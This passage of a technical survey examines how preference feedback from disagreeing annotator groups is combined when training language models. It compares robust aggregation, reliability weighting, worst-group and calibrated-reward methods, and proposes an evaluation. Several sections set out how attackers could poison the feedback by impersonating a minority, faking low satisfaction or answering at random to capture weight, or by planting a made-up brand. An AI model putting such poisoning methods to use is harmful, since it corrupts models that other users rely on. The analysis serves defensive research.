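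Annotators can easily imitate a minority by guessing which response a member of the group would pick, without seeing anyone's gradient. The imitation doesn't have to be perfect. If honest members of a group would choose gentler responses 60% of the time, the rate in a sample of 400 labels has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so attackers could shift it by two points without standing out.

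Collecting feedback for longer shows more precisely what E wants, but it doesn't show why E wants it. In Karimireddy and colleagues' method, participants send running averages of their gradients, which reduces the noise within each participant's data but doesn't remove the differences between participants.

Time does help if one model can satisfy every honest group. The honest groups' gradients then shrink toward zero during training, so a group whose gradient stays large stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the true optimum in this case despite a limited share of attackers, and they expect the condition to hold for most models with enough parameters. A model might be able to satisfy E's objection to the term along with everyone else, since the other groups barely care about it. But if one group wants a blunter reply and another wants a less blunt one, adding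 parameters won't let the model satisfy both in the same reply.

### Errors that no rule can avoid

Karimireddy and colleagues explain why robust rules can fail even without an attacker. Suppose six participants report −1 and five report +1. The average is −0.09, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1. These rules are designed to return a value close to a typical participant's, but no participant in this example is typical of the whole group.

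Their remedy, bucketing, randomly sorts the gradients into buckets of s, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages. This divides the variance between honest inputs by s. However, one corrupt gradient corrupts its bucket's average, so the share of corrupt inputs can grow by up to a factor of s.

The table shows percent accuracy on handwritten digits when participants held different data, with and without buckets of two. In the test without an attack, some digits were also much rarer than others.

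| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Without bucketing, the models trained with the three weakest rules in the first column learned only the most common digits. Larger batches wouldn't have fixed this, because the gradients would have pointed in different directions even without sampling noise.

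Bucketing helps a lone group among five much less. Buckets of two give three averages, only one of which includes E, so the median still excludes E's 0.9. Buckets of three give two averages, and the median of two numbers is their midpoint, so E's value counts again, but any attacker's value would too.

Karimireddy and colleagues also turn the argument about identical gradients into a lower bound. Let δ be the share of corrupt participants and ζ² the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean. However long training lasts, no algorithm can guarantee that the honest participants' average gradient ends up with a squared length below

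δζ²/4.

As in the earlier example with one liar among five groups, the proof compares a world in which a share δ of participants honestly wants something unusual with one in which those participants are attackers pretending to want it. The average gradients that should guide training differ by ζ√δ between the two worlds, so any answer is off by at least half of that in one of them. For groups as varied as A to E, ζ² is about 0.24. With δ = 0.2, the lower bound on the error is 0.11 (0.012 when squared), close to the 0.12 calculated directly.

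Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, studied how close practical rules come to such limits. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if the squared error of its output is never more than κ times the variance of the honest gradients, whichever groups are honest. When f of n groups may be corrupt, no rule can have a κ below

f/(n − 2f).

This limit is 1/3 when one group in five is corrupt, 2 when two in five are, and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is. When corrupt groups are rare, the trimmed mean's κ is within a constant factor of the limit, but the median's κ stays around 1 even with one corrupt group in a hundred.

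Their remedy is nearest neighbor mixing. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each group's gradient with the average of the n − f gradients closest to it, including itself. This changes the coefficient from κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). The new bound can be smaller than κ only when there are more than nine groups in total for every corrupt one, so it does not guarantee an improvement with five groups.

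In the five-group example, mixing removes the little influence E had. With f = 1, mixing replaces each of A to D with their average, and the median is then (0.40, 0.30, −0.0025). The model would learn to use the offensive term slightly more. E's gain, measured by the dot product, falls from 0.019 under the ordinary median to 0.008.

With more participants, mixing clearly helps against attacks. Allouah and colleagues tested it with 17 participants, four of them corrupt, who held very different sets of handwritten digits. Under the most damaging of five attacks, the median alone reached 19% accuracy, compared with 43% with bucketing and 75% with mixing. Plain averaging with no attackers reached 98%.

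Those bounds assume a fixed limit on how much honest groups differ. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the limit grow with the average honest gradient, g:

average squared distance from g ≤ G² + B²|g|².

G² covers disagreement that remains even when the average gradient is zero, and B² controls how fast disagreement grows with the average. They prove that no method can offer any guarantee unless the share of corrupt groups is below 1/(2 + B²). Below that share, the squared length of the final honest gradient can still be as large as

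(G²/4) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

whatever the method. The table applies both results.

| B² | Corrupt share must be below | Unavoidable squared gradient, one corrupt group in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.08 G² |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.13 G² |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 G² |
| 3 | 1/5 | No limit |

In one experiment, ten honest participants each held examples of only one digit. Four robust rules, each combined with mixing, failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the participants.

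The bounds describe classifiers and other models with a well-defined honest average, but the two-worlds proofs don't depend on what the data are about, so they also apply to annotators. But G and B describe only the honest groups, so developers can't measure them without knowing which groups are honest. An attacker's unusual gradient would make the honest groups look more varied than they are.

### Evidence from outside the gradients

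Other evidence can change the estimate of p. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that E is corrupt, and has a check that 95% of honest groups and 30% of corrupt ones would pass. If E passes, the chance that it is corrupt falls to 3%, and the best compromise for the term rises from 0.16 to 0.17. If E fails, the chance rises to 61%, which still leaves a 39% chance that E is honest, and the compromise falls to 0.07.

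Verified identity and a limit on labels per person make it harder to fake a group. If group E has 400 labels and nobody may supply more than 20, taking over the group requires 20 real people instead of one person with 20 accounts. Verification costs money and reduces privacy. It may also drive away people with the most reason to fear being identified, who may belong to the minority the developer wants to protect. And it doesn't stop someone from paying real people to label a certain way.

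Repeated questions catch random answers but are a poor test of sincerity, because a script can repeat its answers perfectly, unlike ordinary people. A strict consistency requirement could therefore remove more honest people than attackers.

A small trusted sample is probably the most direct check. Developers could recruit 50 members of E through an organization they trust and compare their choices with E's open feedback. If 60% of the trusted members object to the term, that estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Developers could then detect an attack that raised the share objecting in the open feedback to 90%, but not one that raised it to 65%. The check also fails if the organization speaks for only part of the community, or if developers never thought to recruit from that group.

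Developers can also ask annotators for their reasons. Someone can check a claim such as "This word is a slur in my region", unlike a gradient entry of 0.9. But writing an explanation takes annotators much longer than clicking, and an attacker can use a language model to produce plausible explanations in bulk. So explanations are useful mainly when they contain something that outside sources can confirm.

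Human reviewers can't interpret parameters, so developers could find the comparisons whose gradients contribute most to a disputed change and send those for review. Reviewing 1,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. Reviewers who don't know the term may wrongly dismiss the objection, and attackers could create enough disputes to overwhelm the reviewers.

### Learning whom to trust from agreement

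Several methods are meant to avoid these drawbacks by estimating each annotator's reliability from the labels. They use a record of who gave which label, which a pooled gradient loses, but they base their estimates on how well annotators agree with the model or with each other.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every comparison has one true answer and that annotator k reports it with probability η. If the current model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, the label is correct with probability

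w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Training gives weight w to the recorded label and 1 − w to its opposite, then sets η to the average w across the annotator's labels.

This can penalize dissent more and more heavily. Suppose the model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.2. If η starts at 0.9 and the model stays the same, η falls to 0.69, then 0.36, then 0.12. Training then mostly uses the opposite of what the annotator said. The decline would usually be slower and might stop earlier, because RE-PO updates η more gradually in practice and most dissenters also give many ordinary answers.

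When Cao and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MultiPref, which has training data from 227 identified annotators, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare responses with GPT-4's. In their main tests, RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model and from 43.6% to 48.3% for Llama 3 with another loss, IPO. The main tests assumed all labels came from one annotator, so the gains there came from treating individual labels as possibly wrong rather than from distinguishing between annotators.

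Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO finds each annotator's true reliability if the model's predictions already match the true preferences. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could cause RE-PO to treat wrong labels as reliable.

RGPO, introduced in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026), estimates each annotator's reliability before training. It alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating how often each annotator would report "first response", "second response" or "tie" for each possible true answer. An annotator's reliability is their average chance of reporting the true answer.

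RGPO drops pairs whose most likely answer is a tie and gives the rest more weight when reliable annotators agree. The weighting is mild. If five equally reliable annotators split three to two, the pair gets a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.88 if they all agree. Dropping ties has a larger effect. It removed 29% of MultiPref and 32% of HelpSteer2, compared with 12% of each when every annotator counted equally.

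With DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised Llama 3's length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. Without the reliability estimates, the win rate was 35.8%, so the estimates accounted for nearly all the gain. Huang and colleagues found that most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had labeled very few pairs. A small minority could therefore look unreliable just because it supplied little feedback.

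HelpSteer2 doesn't identify annotators, so the researchers grouped labels by their position in the record. RGPO still improved results (from 28.8% to 31.8% with DPO), which suggests that part of its benefit doesn't depend on knowing which annotator gave which label. Both studies used language models to judge general response quality, so a model could improve on these tests while serving a minority worse.

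TriTrust-PBRL goes further and can reverse everything a person says. In Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, each annotator k has a trust value α, and the probability that they choose a over b is

σ(α(r(a) − r(b))).

With α = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With α = 0, the choice is random, so the model learns nothing from it. When α is negative, the annotator tends to choose the worse response, so the model learns from the opposite of each choice. Training adjusts the trust values and the shared reward together. Trust rises when an annotator's choices match the current reward and falls below zero when they consistently oppose it.

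However, flipping the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no one can tell from the data whether the model has learned what people want or the opposite. TriTrust-PBRL deals with this by starting all annotators with equal trust and all rewards at zero, so the first step follows whichever side is larger. It also rescales the trust values so that the largest in magnitude is always 1 or −1, and gives less weight to annotators whose trust is near zero.

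This makes the method depend on a "reliable majority", meaning that reliable annotators must outnumber those who systematically oppose the intended reward. For each mix of annotators, the researchers trained a simple reward on simulated feedback 200 times. The table shows how often the reward pointed the right way.

| Annotators | Large random starting reward | Starting reward of zero |
|---|---|---|
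| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

With ten annotators, the version that started from zero succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered those who reversed their answers, and about half the time when the two groups were equal in size. Annotators who answered at random had little effect on where this boundary fell. An annotator who reversed answers only some of the time ended up with trust near zero or slightly above, rather than below.

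Hosseini and colleagues then tested the method on simulated robot control, with three reliable annotators and one who always chose the worse behavior. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. The best rival method succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and standard training almost never did. The advantage was smaller when the fourth annotator answered at random. In another task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random annotators with one who always chose the worse behavior raised the score from 263 to 533, because consistently wrong answers still carry information about which behavior is better.

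The annotators in these experiments were all simulated and shared one underlying goal. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting a dissenter's feedback could override valid preferences when people hold different values. In the five-group example, if the comparisons varied only in bluntness, E would consistently oppose the reward and its trust would turn negative. With a trust of −1, E's −0.5 would count as +0.5, raising the average change in bluntness from 0.14 to 0.34. That is higher than the median of 0.30, which ignores E's objection.

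If the comparisons covered all three features, E would start out trusted, because its dot product with the average is positive. So whether the method treats E as trusted or inverts it depends partly on which comparisons developers collect.

These methods make the most sense where annotators provide evidence about a fact. The argument about identical gradients also applies to them, because if E's honest members and a team of impostors give the same labels, they get the same reliability scores.

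### Sincere groups that exaggerate

Real members of a group can also misrepresent how much they care. Suppose a member of E is choosing between an accurate but blunt response and a gentler, less accurate one. If they value accuracy at two points and bluntness at minus one, they would honestly choose the accurate response 73% of the time. By never choosing it, they make their dislike of bluntness look stronger than it is.

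*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. The paper shows that two existing methods for learning from diverse preferences aren't strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic annotator can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

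Any strategyproof method, meaning one that no annotator can manipulate, can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare with k annotators, or a fifth with five. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can produce terrible outcomes for most voters.

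The researchers therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's reward parameters separately, with a margin of uncertainty, and takes the median of each parameter across annotators. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favorable values within those margins. With n comparisons per annotator, the possible gain from misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The guarantee assumes that the model's features can vary independently, so that, for example, a response can combine any level of accuracy with any level of bluntness. The bound on lost welfare also includes a term that shrinks only as the number of annotators grows, so the bound would be weak with only five groups.

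Taking the median removes E's incentive to exaggerate, but it also discards most of E's honest concern about the term. Identity checks, repeated questions and stated reasons wouldn't distinguish strong, honest concern from exaggeration, because the people are real and their reasons are true. A trusted sample might, if its members had no incentive to exaggerate.

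## What to do where the groups do not agree

A consensus method updates the model only where the groups agree. On everything else, the model still behaves like the reference model, and that behavior can favor one side as much as any update would.

Suppose groups A to D want replies with a bluntness of 6 on a ten-point scale, and E wants 2. If the reference model is at 3, leaving it unchanged keeps it one point from what E wants and three points from what the others want. If the reference model is at 6, leaving it unchanged gives A to D exactly what they want and keeps it four points from what E wants. The text and earlier training that shaped the reference model determine which of these happens, and the feedback has no influence.

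### How neutral the starting point is

*APPA* gives some idea of how uneven a starting point can be. It had language models predict how a typical group would answer survey questions, then scored the predictions against each group's estimated answers, with 1 as a perfect match. Across US demographic groups, Google's small Gemma-2-2B model averaged 0.763 but scored 0.658 for the worst-served group. Fine-tuning on the most common answer to each question raised these scores to 0.835 and 0.714, widening the gap from 0.105 to 0.121.

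Preference learning starts from the fine-tuned model, so wherever a consensus rule blocks an update, the model keeps its lean toward the most common answer. The original model was much more even between countries. On a different measure, it averaged 0.682 and scored 0.672 for the worst-served country.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, also found differences between groups before preference learning. Their model was worse at distinguishing preferred from rejected answers for two of five countries. They attribute this to the original language model, because fine-tuning that model had worked equally well for every country.

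### What leaving out disputed feedback costs

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used real people's ratings to test several ways of handling disagreement. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and on average their ratings differed 85% of the time.

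The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, treating disagreement in five ways. The table shows the average change in the models' toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with no training.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
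| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Training only on unanimous ratings achieved about a sixth of the improvement from keeping all the ratings. Much of the gap may be due to the amount of data, since an 85% disagreement rate leaves only about 260 responses. But averaging the ratings worked much better than using one person's, even though both give one label per response. The other people's ratings evidently contained useful information even when they conflicted.

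This is an indirect warning for consensus methods, because Ali and colleagues filtered labels, while a gradient mask can still learn from disputed labels. They also used GPT-4o-mini to score toxicity, so the results show how well each model met one standard, not how well it served people who disagree with it.

The models' behavior also depended on whose ratings they were trained on. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised scores for emotional awareness by 0.049.

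### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose an egalitarian rule for disputes: make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Their method works like this:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrain each reward model on its own annotators, and repeat until the clusters settle.
2. Calculate each cluster's average reward for the language model's current responses.
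3. Update the language model to raise the lowest of these averages, with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. Then return to step 2.

MGDA and CAGrad also help the group that gains least from a single step, whereas MaxMin-RLHF helps the group whose reward is lowest overall, however much it gained in the last step.

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the rule by proving that a single reward model must fall short for a group with distinctive preferences. Their lower bound on the shortfall grows as the group's share of the population shrinks. In a test with annotators simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model predicted the choices of two equally large groups with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller one, which is worse than guessing.

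They then trained Tulu 2 models with seven billion parameters for three pairs of groups, and GPT-4 compared the responses with those of the original model. With a ten-to-one imbalance between the groups, models trained on a single reward won an average of 55% of comparisons by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. Models trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57% by both groups' standards. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the individual results are imprecise.

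The larger groups lost nothing, which suggests that one model could satisfy both sides. The same was true in a smaller experiment with film reviews. There, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and a short, positive review satisfies both groups.

The rule has a drawback when groups want opposite things, because one dissenting group can have as much influence as all the others combined. Suppose A to D want a bluntness of 6, E wants 2, and satisfaction falls with distance from the ideal. The rule gives 4, which is two points from every group's ideal, while minimizing the average squared distance would give 5.2.

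The rule also compares reward levels between groups, which Bradley-Terry scores can't support on their own. Adding two points to every score in E's reward model wouldn't change any predicted choice, but it could stop E from counting as the worst-served group. Developers therefore have to choose a zero point for each group's scores. If they set every group's reward for the reference model to zero, the worst-served group becomes the one that has gained least relative to that model, so the reference model again influences the result.

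Ramesh and colleagues avoid comparing rewards by applying the same idea to the DPO loss. Their method minimizes the largest loss of any group. When training draws a comparison from group g, it multiplies that group's weight by

e^(η × loss × N/N_g),

where η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from group g. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and takes a gradient step in proportion to g's weight. The factor N/N_g keeps small groups from falling behind merely because training draws their comparisons less often.

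On survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, the method did better than standard training on the worst group's loss and accuracy by giving more weight to the two countries that started out behind. But each prompt named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each one. The experiment therefore tests whether training neglects a country, but not how to choose one answer for countries that disagree.

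Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a setting to balance conservatism against average performance. They also found that the rule had little advantage when groups had similar amounts of data and were about equally hard to learn.

### How attackers can exploit dissatisfaction

A rule that helps the least satisfied group gives every group a reason to report low satisfaction. Suppose developers must choose between three models, and each group reports its satisfaction with each model on a scale from 0 to 1. One group, E, has been taken over by attackers who want model 3.

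| | A to D, each | E, honest report | E, false report | Lowest, if E is honest | Lowest, if E lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If every group reports honestly, the worst-group rule picks model 2. If E falsely reports zero satisfaction with models 1 and 2, the rule picks model 3, and satisfaction in the other four groups falls to 0.1. Averaging would pick model 1 in both cases, since E's lie only lowers that model's average from 0.74 to 0.64.

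Developers could limit the damage by capping each group's weight. If E's weight can't exceed 40%, twice an equal share, model 1 scores 0.48 after the lie and model 3 scores 0.42, so the attack fails. But the cap also affects E when E is honest. Model 1 would then score 0.68 and model 2 would score 0.60, so E wouldn't get model 2, as it would have without the cap.

Attackers can also exploit a method that uses the loss instead of reported satisfaction, because some groups are harder to predict. If annotators in A to D choose the same response 90% of the time, even a perfect model of their choices has a loss of 0.33. If E's annotators click at random, the lowest possible loss for E is 0.69. With these losses and η = 0.01, Ramesh and colleagues' formula would give E about 91% of the weight after 1,000 steps. Attackers could answer most comparisons at random to keep the loss high and use the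 rest to push for the change they want. An honest group whose members disagree with each other would also gain weight, but its members would not get a better result.

These are problems of exaggeration, which Kleine Buening and colleagues study for RLHF in general. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, in the limit where annotators can misreport only which response they prefer and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a rule nobody can manipulate. But developers would then lose the information about strength of preference that could justify helping E.

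### Shifting weight toward neglected groups

A gentler approach gives every group some weight and adjusts the weights during training. Srewa and colleagues tested this in their federated evaluation and developed it further in *APPA*. The server keeps a running score h for each group, made up of 80% of the old score and 20% of the latest average reward. Each group's weight is then proportional to

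e^((1 − h)/0.1).

If A to D score 0.8 and E scores 0.6, E's weight rises from 20% to 65%. The combined reward is the logarithm of the average of e^(weight × reward) across groups. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the server switches to a plain average, but this can happen while a noticeable gap remains. For example, if four groups had rewards of 0.8 and E had 0.65 on every question, *APPA* would already use the plain average.

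The 2025 evaluation compared four ways of combining the groups' rewards: adaptive weights, the average, the lowest and the highest. The model had to predict survey answers from many countries. With one of the reward measures, all four rules had the same average error (0.05) and the same error for the worst-served country (0.06). Even the rule that used only the highest reward did no worse than the others, so the countries probably didn't disagree enough to test the rules. Srewa and colleagues warn that this dataset may make alignment across groups relatively easy.

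When the model had to rank the answers, adaptive weights gave the best average score, 0.61 compared with 0.58 for plain averaging. But the worst-served country scored slightly higher with plain averaging, 0.47 compared with 0.45.

*APPA*'s later results, from three small models, were better. Its improvement of up to 28% comes from ranking answers across countries with Gemma-2-2B:

| Model | Average score | Worst-served country |
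|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.461 | 0.434 |
| After fine-tuning on the most common answers | 0.339 | 0.329 |
| Average reward | 0.469 | 0.359 |
| Lowest reward | 0.475 | 0.420 |
| *APPA* | 0.511 | 0.461 |

The model's score for the worst-served country was 0.461 with *APPA*, compared with 0.359 with averaging. The score had been 0.434 before any training, so *APPA* improved it by only about 6%. Averaging left that country worse off than before training, mainly because the preparatory fine-tuning had done so much harm.

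On the easier task of predicting the share of people who chose each answer, *APPA* raised Gemma's worst score from 0.812 to 0.843. But on the task of ranking answers for US demographic groups, training on the lowest reward did slightly better than *APPA* for the worst group on two of the three models. All the rewards came from a small network that estimates each group's answers, so these experiments didn't involve live feedback.

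Attackers can exploit the weights as easily as the worst-group rule. Suppose all five groups have a score of 0.8, and attackers in E start giving every response zero reward. After five rounds, E's score has fallen to 0.26 and its weight has risen from 20% to 98%. If the attackers then reward only the rare responses they want, E's score stays low and training reinforces those responses almost exclusively. A cap on the weights would help here too.

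### Keeping several reward functions

All of these rules produce a single compromise. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward functions to preserve the disagreement. Under their condition, called pairwise calibration, if 60% of annotators prefer response a to response b, functions with 60% of the total weight should also prefer a. A single function can prefer only one of the two responses, so its squared error on this pair is at least 0.4², or 0.16.

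The method needs only the percentage of annotators who chose each option in a pair, not who gave which label. It trains the first reward function on these percentages. It then trains each further function on the remaining errors and recalculates all the weights after adding it.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of functions is computationally intractable in general, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. On four preference datasets, two to four functions usually matched the annotators' split better than the best possible single function, and improvements leveled off at around six.

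Developers could train a language model on each function and use the set in three ways:

- They could show users a range of answers, or combine them into one statement.
- They could let users pick the model that suits them.
- They could choose a model at random for each request, in proportion to its weight.

Random choice has a clear advantage over worst-group rules because it limits attackers' influence to roughly their share of the annotators. But it works badly when one group has a concern and the others are indifferent. If E's annotators always avoid the insulting term and the other four groups choose at random, 60% of all choices avoid it. A majority rule would then always avoid the term, while a calibrated set would give 40% of the weight to functions that favor using it. The same problem arises with facts, where matching the annotators means reproducing their mistakes.

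Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove functions that disagree with the population far more often than the best function, the one that disagrees least. This method can remove a minority's function as easily as an attacker's. If 10% of people oppose the other 90% on every pair, the majority's function disagrees with a random person 10% of the time and the minority's function does so 90% of the time. Even a lenient cutoff of eight times the lowest rate, or 80%, would remove the minority's function.

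For highly contested issues, the researchers suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views, but they add that answers that seem neutral can still be biased. They measured the reward functions and used them to rank sampled responses, but didn't train separate language models on them.

### Separate modules and user choice

If groups don't have to share an answer, the simplest solution may be to keep one shared model and add a small module for each group, such as the adapters that MoPLEx trains for its clusters. Srewa and colleagues describe Group Preference Optimization, which adds a small network that predicts a group's preferences from a few examples, and PluralLLM, which trains such a network without collecting the groups' raw answers. *MPO* (2025) proposes mixing different preference alignments in a post-processing step, citing practical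 limitations of MaxMin-RLHF.

Modules also limit the damage from poisoned feedback. If attackers take over group E, they can corrupt E's module, but they can't change what other groups' users see unless E's feedback also trains the shared model.

People within the same group still disagree, however. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement on toxicity within each gender, political and ethnic group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A module for conservatives or for women would therefore still average over people who disagree. A module for group E would also have only E's labels to be trained on, and the system would need a way to identify which users belong to E.

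Letting users choose a setting avoids guessing who they are. This works well for bluntness, which mostly affects the person reading the reply, but less well for the insulting term, because someone in group A might use the model to write to someone in group E. A public notice or a shared document also has only one version, so somebody still has to decide what it should contain. Halpern and colleagues cite the risk that personalization creates echo chambers as a reason to keep the number of models small.

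### A combined procedure

Developers could use consensus for the shared part of the task and an explicit rule for each kind of dispute. The following procedure is an untested proposal:

1. Train a shared model with a consensus method. Then find the comparisons that it still predicts badly for some groups and on which other groups make the opposite choice.
2. Ask reviewers to sort these comparisons into facts, style, offense and contested values, much as Coyne recommends.
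3. Settle facts with outside evidence.
4. Make style a user setting, and publish the default.
5. Accept a concern about offense that only one group raises if the other groups lose little and a trusted sample of that group confirms it.
6. For contested values, show several views. Where the system can give only one answer, hold a vote with a threshold fixed in advance.
7. Cap each group's weight wherever a rule favors dissatisfied groups.

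In the five-group example, all five groups would get the accuracy update of 0.40. If a trusted sample confirmed E's concern, the shared model would also get the average update of 0.178 for avoiding the term. Bluntness would become a setting that users choose for themselves. E's gain, measured by the dot product as before, would be 0.32, compared with 0.25 under plain averaging. Users in A who chose blunter replies, with a change of 0.3, would gain 0.25, compared with 0.20 under plain averaging.

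The results are this good because each feature has its own parameter. In a real language model, a module for bluntness might also affect accuracy, and step 1 could miss disputes that the groups' comparisons didn't cover. Reviewers would also have considerable power, because they would choose which rule applies when they classify a dispute as a matter of style or of contested values.

In the closest tested example, Kim and colleagues used brief personal fine-tuning to adapt an averaged reward model to each simulated participant. Their result supports combining a shared model with smaller adjustments. But it is still unknown whether a consensus method would provide a better starting point than averaging for real annotators.

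## Testing whether a consensus method helped

No one seems to have published a test of a sign-agreement mask on groups of people who disagree. Most studies of attacks use different models and data from studies of fairness, so it is hard to tell how much a given amount of protection against attacks harms a minority. A single experiment could measure both the protection and the harm.

### Four versions of the training data

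Suppose researchers have ten equally large groups of annotators, eight of which are always ordinary. The ninth is either a sincere minority or another ordinary group, and the tenth is either a team of attackers or another ordinary group. Replacing groups instead of adding them keeps the total at ten, so a threshold of 8 out of 10 means the same thing in every run. The table shows what researchers can measure with each version of the data.

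| | No attackers | Attackers in one group |
|---|---|---|
| No sincere minority | Cost of the rule when there is nothing to defend against | Protection from the attack |
| Sincere minority | Harm to the minority | Protection and harm together |

The last combination can produce results you couldn't predict from the others. For example, a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end might drop the minority's value and keep the attackers' values.

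The researchers then train a model on each version with each of six rules: plain averaging, the AND-mask with agreement thresholds of 8, 9 and 10 out of 10, a trimmed mean, and Ramesh and colleagues' worst-group form of DPO. At a threshold of 10, the minority or the attackers can block a change alone. At 9 they can block it only together, and at 8 they can't block it.

The attackers need a goal that no honest group shares, such as making the model recommend a made-up brand. If they wanted the same thing as the minority, the researchers couldn't tell stopping the attack from ignoring the minority. The researchers should also repeat the attack with the same number of false labels spread across all ten groups, since a mask gives much less protection against that. In total, the test needs six versions of the data and 36 training runs, or 108 with three random starts for each.

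### What to measure

Four results matter for each model:

- **Attack success** is how often the model recommends the brand, minus how often it does so after training without attackers.
- **Average agreement** is how often the model prefers the same response as honest annotators whose feedback it didn't train on.
- **Worst-group agreement** is the same figure for the honest group that the model serves worst.
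- **Discarded gradient** is the share of each group's squared gradient length that lies on blocked parameters.

An average can hide harm to a minority. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) simulated letting samples of Americans choose one language model for everyone. The models chosen by samples of 100 white people tended to suit the whole population better than those chosen by representative samples, but they left non-white people worse off.

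The share of each group's gradient that a mask discards shows which groups it disadvantages while training is still running. In the five-group example, a threshold of 4 out of 5 discards 66% of E's gradient and less than 0.1% of A's. Unanimity discards 87% of E's and 36% of A's. The median has no mask, so the researchers could instead compare each group's gain with its gain under averaging. E's gain is 92% smaller under the median.

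The lowest score among several groups is biased downward. If a model agreed with each of ten groups 70% of the time and researchers tested it on 200 comparisons per group, the lowest score would average about 65%. Researchers can avoid this bias by naming the minority in advance, or by using half of the test data to find the worst-served group and the other half to measure the model's agreement with it.

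### Ruling out easier explanations

A mask might improve results for reasons unrelated to consensus. The first control is a random mask that blocks updates to as many parameters in each layer as the consensus mask does. Joo and colleagues improved language-model training by about the same amount whether they randomly skipped updates to single parameters, columns or whole blocks. A refined version of their method didn't improve an image classifier, so random masking may explain more of the benefit in language models than in the image experiments that provide much of the evidence on masks.

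A random mask redrawn at every step eventually lets every parameter be updated, whereas real disagreement can block the same parameters throughout training. A better control computes the real mask but applies each parameter's mask value to a different parameter in the same layer, using the same pairing at every step.

The second control is averaging with a lower learning rate. Masks make updates smaller, and a model that stays close to the reference model learns little of the attack, so the researchers should lower the rate until the averaged model has drifted as far from the reference model as the masked one. Scaling down the gradients instead wouldn't work with Adam, which largely cancels any constant factor. If attack success is 60% with ordinary averaging, 20% with the mask and 21% with averaging at the lower rate, the mask protects the model mainly by reducing how much the model learns.

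Third, the researchers can use averaging but train only on the comparisons with the largest gaps in reward, to test whether the mask's benefit comes from ignoring unclear comparisons. This filter achieved more than half of ConGrad's improvement on Llama. Li and colleagues also filtered by the difference in length between responses, which is worth copying because reward models often give long answers higher scores.

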